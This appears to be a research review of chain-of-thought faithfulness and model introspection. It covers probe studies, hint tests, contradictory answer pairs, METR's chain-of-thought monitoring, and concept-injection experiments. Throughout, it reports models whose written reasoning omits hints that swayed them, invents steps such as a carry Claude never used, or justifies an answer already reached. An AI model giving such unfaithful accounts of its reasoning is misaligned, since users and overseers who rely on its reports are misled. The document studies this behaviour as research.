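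Better evidence for this explanation comes from giving the same models different kinds of question. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, two large models trained to reason at length before answering. It used three methods at successive points in each model's reasoning. The first predicted the model's final answer with probes, and the second cut the reasoning short and asked for an answer. In the third, another model read the text so far and judged whether it had indicated an answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start, long before the model reading the text could identify an answer. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began with low accuracy and improved gradually.

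Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch as the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy rose and how fast the reader's did. A difference of 0 suggests that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the model reaches it. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some of its reasoning on the harder science questions still came after it had settled on an answer. Within the DeepSeek-R1 family, the probes detected answers to the recall questions earlier in the largest model than in the smallest. A question that one model must work through may be simple recall for another.

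Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, found a similar pattern by inserting an error into a correct chain of thought and making the model continue from there. Gemma 2 9B reached a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on grade-school math problems and 40.9% on a harder set of reasoning tasks. The kinds of error differed between the two sets, but numerical errors alone misled it in 64.5% of cases on multistep arithmetic from the harder set. Gemma could still read the question and redo the damaged step as it continued, so it could ignore an error without having the answer in advance. This may explain why the grade-school figure is low even though the written steps mattered a great deal in the equation study.

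Jia and Mu also give a reason for caution about probes. They trained some to predict whether Gemma would ignore the error, correct it or follow it. Accuracy was 99.9% when a simple keyword rule assigned the labels, but fell to 75.0% on the same internal activity when a language model assigned them, because the keyword labels had partly tracked the type of error inserted. Pushing Gemma's activity along a single probe direction also didn't change whether it ignored, corrected or followed the error, so a probe can predict a behaviour even when it can't be used to control it.

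For models trained to reason at length, the evidence that early decisions cause the final answer is mixed. Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller relative of the model Boppana's team studied. The probes did much worse on every task except anachronisms, and steering had almost no effect even on that task. They suspect that such models rely more on what they have written. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a different decision in reasoning models, whether to call an external tool. In some cases, a probe could detect this choice before the model produced its first reasoning token. Steering reversed the choice in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, and the reasoning that followed often justified the reversed choice.

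## Tests of what models say about their own reasoning

Researchers estimate how often models' explanations are wrong by running the same test on hundreds or thousands of prompts. They usually examine only the model's inputs and outputs, so they seldom learn what happened inside it.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In the most common test, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours option A. The hint plays the same role as the user's suggested answer in the cosine problem. If the model switches to A when given the hint, the hint probably caused the switch, so the chain of thought should mention it. The score is the percentage of these switches where the chain of thought mentions the hint.

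Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Reasoning for No Reason*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes six types of hint, from a user's tentative opinion to a message that the model has gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it seemed to have relied on it, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%.

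These figures are low, but models trained to reason at length still seem to do better than ordinary ones. In a similar test, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that R1 described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

R1's score varies considerably between studies, though. *Lie to Me* (2026) put it at 74.8%, almost twice Chen's figure, which still means R1 left out the hint in about a quarter of the cases where the hint influenced its answer. The paper suggested three reasons for the higher score: its hints were more explicit, the company serving R1 may have updated the model, and its judge, another language model, used a broader definition of acknowledging a hint. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, argues from such differences that faithfulness, as these tests define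 it, is not an objective property of a model.

Current models are harder to test. Newer Claude models follow wrong hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to score. Many recent commercial models show only a summary of their reasoning, and a hint missing from the summary may have appeared in the full text. There is therefore no settled rate for the models of late 2026, and Chen's 25% describes a model that is nearly two years old.

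It is also unclear how much it proves when a chain of thought fails to mention the hint. A chain of thought describes a computation spread across a whole network in a few lines of prose, so it has to leave things out. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test mistakes this incompleteness for unfaithfulness. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed the hint test were faithful according to other tests. Letting models generate more text raised the share of chains of thought that mentioned the hint, to as much as 90% in some settings. An unmentioned hint could also influence the written steps, which in turn influenced the answer.

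*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that a model might leave out a hint because sentences in a chain of thought generally help the model reach the answer, and mentioning the hint may not. The hint can still nudge the reasoning along the way, so the whole text need not be a justification for a decision already made.

These are good objections to treating every omission as a failure. They apply less to the cosine problem with a hint, where Claude misrepresented a step rather than just leaving something out.

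### Contradictions without planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) tested 15 models for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions with no hints. The models answered pairs of questions such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", where one answer must be yes and the other no. Sometimes a model gave the same answer to both, with a plausible argument each time.

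In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of a salt flat in Argentina. It said no, correctly reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it usually said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. The model didn't mention a preference for "no" in either argument, but such a preference would explain both answers.

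The researchers took ten responses to each question and flagged a pair only if it met three conditions:

- The share of correct answers differed by at least 50 percentage points between the two questions.
- The model's answers to that whole group of questions (those comparing the length of books, say) leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 points.
- The question it did worse on was the one whose correct answer went against that leaning.

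For instance, a model might answer one question correctly nine times out of ten but its reverse only three times out of ten. That gap is large enough, but the pair counts only if the errors also follow the model's general leaning.

Claude 3.5 Haiku, the model whose addition the 2025 team traced, had 7.42% of its pairs flagged, or roughly 359 of 4,834. GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate, 13.49%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate was 1.84% without extended thinking and 0.04%, or two pairs, with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens. The rate was slightly higher with a budget of 64,000 tokens than with 1,024. With the larger budget, the model invented reasons to answer yes or no to some questions that it had declined to answer with the smaller budget for lack of information.

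The 7.42% figure is the share of question pairs on which Haiku systematically contradicted itself, not the share of its chains of thought that are unfaithful. These two measures can differ widely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost never contradicted itself here but mentioned only a quarter of the hints in Chen's test. The pair test also misses explanations that are consistently wrong. For example, Claude would pass if it answered 95 to both 36+59 and 59+36 and wrongly said each time that it had carried the one.

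The cause of the contradictions is also uncertain. Changing the order of a question might change which facts a model recalls, and it could then argue honestly from those facts to a different answer. Arcuschin and colleagues think this can't fully explain the contradictions. In the typical model with enough flagged pairs to analyse, 18% of those pairs involved the same facts but different arguments. Probes could also detect some of the leaning before the reasoning began.

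The researchers found a closer parallel to Claude's imaginary calculator in answers to problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. One problem asks for which *n* the equation 2*aⁿ* + 3*bⁿ* = 4*cⁿ* has solutions in positive integers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended thinking, tried a single example for *n* = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every *n* from 2 upwards. Its final answer, that only *n* = 1 works, is correct. When the researchers showed the step to the same model in a new conversation, it judged the deduction invalid. Nobody traced the computation behind the original answer, so the model may have remembered the answer, guessed it, or had a better reason that it didn't write down. All three reasoning models the researchers tested took shortcuts like this less often than their ordinary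 counterparts.

### How much the written steps reveal

In most hint tests, the model can use the hint without writing out any reasoning, since it only has to copy a letter. The results may be quite different when a calculation is too hard to finish in one forward pass, because the model then has to store intermediate results in its text, where anyone can read them.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this by giving models clues to questions they could not otherwise answer. Its *Progress Report June-August 2025* reports that when a model needed a chain of thought to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always tell from the text that the model was using one. This is the best reason to think that chains of thought can be informative even when they are incomplete. The result also fits the finding by Kudo and colleagues that models often worked out the values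 in a chain of equations only as they wrote them.

METR's finding is compatible with both of Claude's misleading accounts in arithmetic. Claude can add 36 and 59 without writing any steps, and dividing 4 by 5 is also easy, so the text didn't have to contain the real method in either case. The finding also concerns whether a reader can detect the use of a clue, which is a less demanding standard than whether each written step is accurate.

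How much a model depends on its written steps can vary with its training, as Dalton found for long addition in Olmo 3. Hiding a statement that applied a carry or split up a number changed later predictions more in the two later versions of Olmo than in the early one. Hiding a restatement of the problem had little effect in any version. But relying on the written steps doesn't guarantee that they help. The intermediate version was about as sensitive to statements about carries as the final one but lacked its gain in accuracy.

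Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), a group led from Oxford, make the main case against reading chains of thought as explanations in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. First, each step must matter, so that replacing it with its opposite would change the answer. A model fails this condition if it miscalculates the third side of a triangle as 16 and then uses the correct 13 without saying so. Second, the answer must depend on the stated steps and not on something else, such as a hint that the model copies. Third, the explanation must include every critical cause, though not every internal operation. Fourth, the reasoning must be sound. This last condition is odd for faithfulness, because an accurate account of bad reasoning would fail it, and Barez and colleagues accept that it isn't strict.

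They argue that researchers rely on chains of thought far more than the evidence allows. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 chain-of-thought papers dated April 2024 to June 2025. In 21.7% of the papers, a method or a safety claim depended on the chain of thought reflecting the model's actual computation. The same was true of 14 of 35 papers on medical AI. The figures predate most of the 2026 work and depend on a single model's classifications.

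They cite the 36+59 case as an example of a chain of thought that leaves out a shortcut, a type of failure they call "lossy, not false". That description doesn't fit very well, because Claude gave its account after answering, and the account included a carry Claude hadn't used as well as omitting the lookup-table features.

Barez and colleagues reply briefly to Zaman and Srivastava, accepting that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but saying that any notable amount of it is still dangerous. That is a reasonable warning to a hospital, for example, but it doesn't show how often models are unfaithful. The two sides give fairly similar practical advice. Barez and colleagues recommend continuing to use chains of thought for monitoring, as METR does, and object mainly to treating them as sufficient explanations without further checks.

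### Predicting one's own behaviour

Claude's account of carrying raises the separate question of whether a model can report on its own workings at all. A model has privileged access if it can use information about those workings that an outside observer of its behaviour can't. Without that access, a model asked how it reached an answer can do little more than a stranger could by reading the transcript.

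The standard test compares a model with a second model. Researchers train both on the same data about the first model, then ask both new questions about it. If the first model has privileged access to itself, it should answer more accurately.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, used a looser version with no such training. They asked models, for example, to predict a particular word of a reply they had not yet written, or which side they would take in an ethical dilemma after reasoning about it. On average, models predicted their own behaviour better than other models predicted it, but the other models had not learned from data about the model in question, which put them at a disadvantage. Naphade and colleagues distinguish predicting one's behaviour from knowing the mechanism behind it, which they did not test but describe as very limited even in large models.

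In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues ran the stricter test in *Would This Change Your Answer?* They built an automated system that finds odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misread the range of a function, *randomNum(max, min)*, in 26 of 30 responses. When the system renamed the inputs *a* and *b*, the error appeared in only 1 of 30, so the original names presumably caused it.

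They then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their behaviour. Training improved the predictions considerably, even on hint questions left out of the training data. But when they trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on data about themselves and about each other, each model predicted the other about as well as the other predicted itself, which is no evidence of privileged access. The trained models also did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcript.

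This study bears on Claude's arithmetic only indirectly, because whether an edit would change an answer is a question about behaviour. A model could predict that 36+58 gives 94 while knowing nothing about how it adds. Still, if models have no special insight into which parts of a prompt affected them, it would be surprising if they had much insight into their lookup-table features.

Karvonen and colleagues also gave Opus 4.8 the output of three tools that read a model's internal activity, one of which breaks it down into features. None of the tools improved Opus 4.8's predictions. They often identified both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The study did not test attribution graphs, which are designed to show such links.

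### Reporting injected concepts

Jack Lindsey, the first author of the 2025 tracing paper, tested self-reports by changing a model's internal state and asking the model about it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey recorded a model's activity on text in capital letters and subtracted its activity on a comparison text to get a pattern for "all caps". Lindsey then added this pattern to the activity of Claude Opus 4.1 while asking whether it noticed an injected thought. Claude said it did, and connected the thought with loudness or shouting. It reported the injection before it had written anything from which it could have inferred the concept.

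Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when Lindsey used the best layer and strength. Some of the other Claude models succeeded less often. Claude may have made up the further details it gave, such as that the thought felt unnaturally intense.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a test of after-the-fact explanations. Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into Claude's reply where it made no sense, then asked Claude about it. Claude called it an accident. But when Lindsey also added a "bread" pattern to Claude's internal activity before that point, Claude said it had intended the word. Claude therefore seems to use its earlier internal state as well as the text to judge whether it meant to write something.

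Lindsey requires that a model's report about itself be accurate to count as introspection, and gives models' descriptions of how they calculate as an example of reports that can fail this test. The report must also depend on the state it describes, through a route inside the model, and on the model registering that state as its own. A later Claude might correctly describe two parallel pathways for addition because its training text covered them, but that wouldn't be introspection.

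In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (May 2026), Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel dispute how much such results show. They accept that injection tests require privileged access, since nothing in the prompt reveals the injected concept. But they object that a model might notice only that something is unusual, without representing that someone has altered its internal state.

To separate the two, the researchers added trials in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with some concept, without changing its internal activity. They used open models because outsiders cannot run Lindsey's experiment on Claude. Like Claude, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B could tell injections from normal trials, but they often reported an injection after the obsessive prompt too. Even when given a third option for manipulated prompts, the models failed to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

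Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models lack introspection, and the open models may work differently from Claude. A general sense of strangeness doesn't explain how Claude could name the injected concept, although the injection might directly influence its choice of words.

The second test they challenged has models learn, from examples, to predict labels that researchers computed from the models' own activity. A simple classifier that saw only the input did at least as well as the models. When the labels were made unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than if they had always guessed the most common label. This result is more damaging than the one on injections, because it means the models' earlier success required no privileged access to their own activity.

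Neither side of this dispute tested whether a model can describe a method. To explain how it added 36 and 59, a model would have to report several states and how each affected the next, whereas noticing the concept "bread" requires reporting only one.

### Training a model to describe its features

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained several models to describe what features from Llama 3.1 8B respond to. Each model received a feature's pattern directly as input, and existing automatic labels served as the correct answers. The researchers then tested the models on new features and on complete patterns of activity, neither of which were in the training data.

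| Model giving the description | Score on new features | Score on complete patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model described) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, after aligning its activity with the smaller model's | 74.1 | 33.8 |

The first score is a language model's rating of how well the description matches the existing label. The second measures how well the description predicts where in a text the pattern is active. Both are out of 100.

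Llama 3.1 8B described its own features better than Qwen or the much larger Llama described them, which Li and colleagues take as evidence of privileged access. But its close relatives did about as well on new features, and aligning the larger model's activity with the smaller one's closed most of the gap on those features. The advantage may therefore come largely from encoding information in a similar way. The descriptions are still useful, but this is a weaker kind of self-knowledge than "privileged access" suggests. Training was also essential, since an untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored only 40.1 on new features, even counting the best of five attempts.

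Another of their tasks is more relevant to how models calculate. They replaced part of a model's activity on one prompt with its activity on another, and trained models to predict whether and how the output would change. Here too, models did better at explaining themselves. The equivalent for Claude's addition would be predicting how swapping one lookup-table feature for another changes the citation year. A model that could do this reliably would know something about how it adds, but it might still tell users that it carries the one unless the training also changed how it answers ordinary questions.
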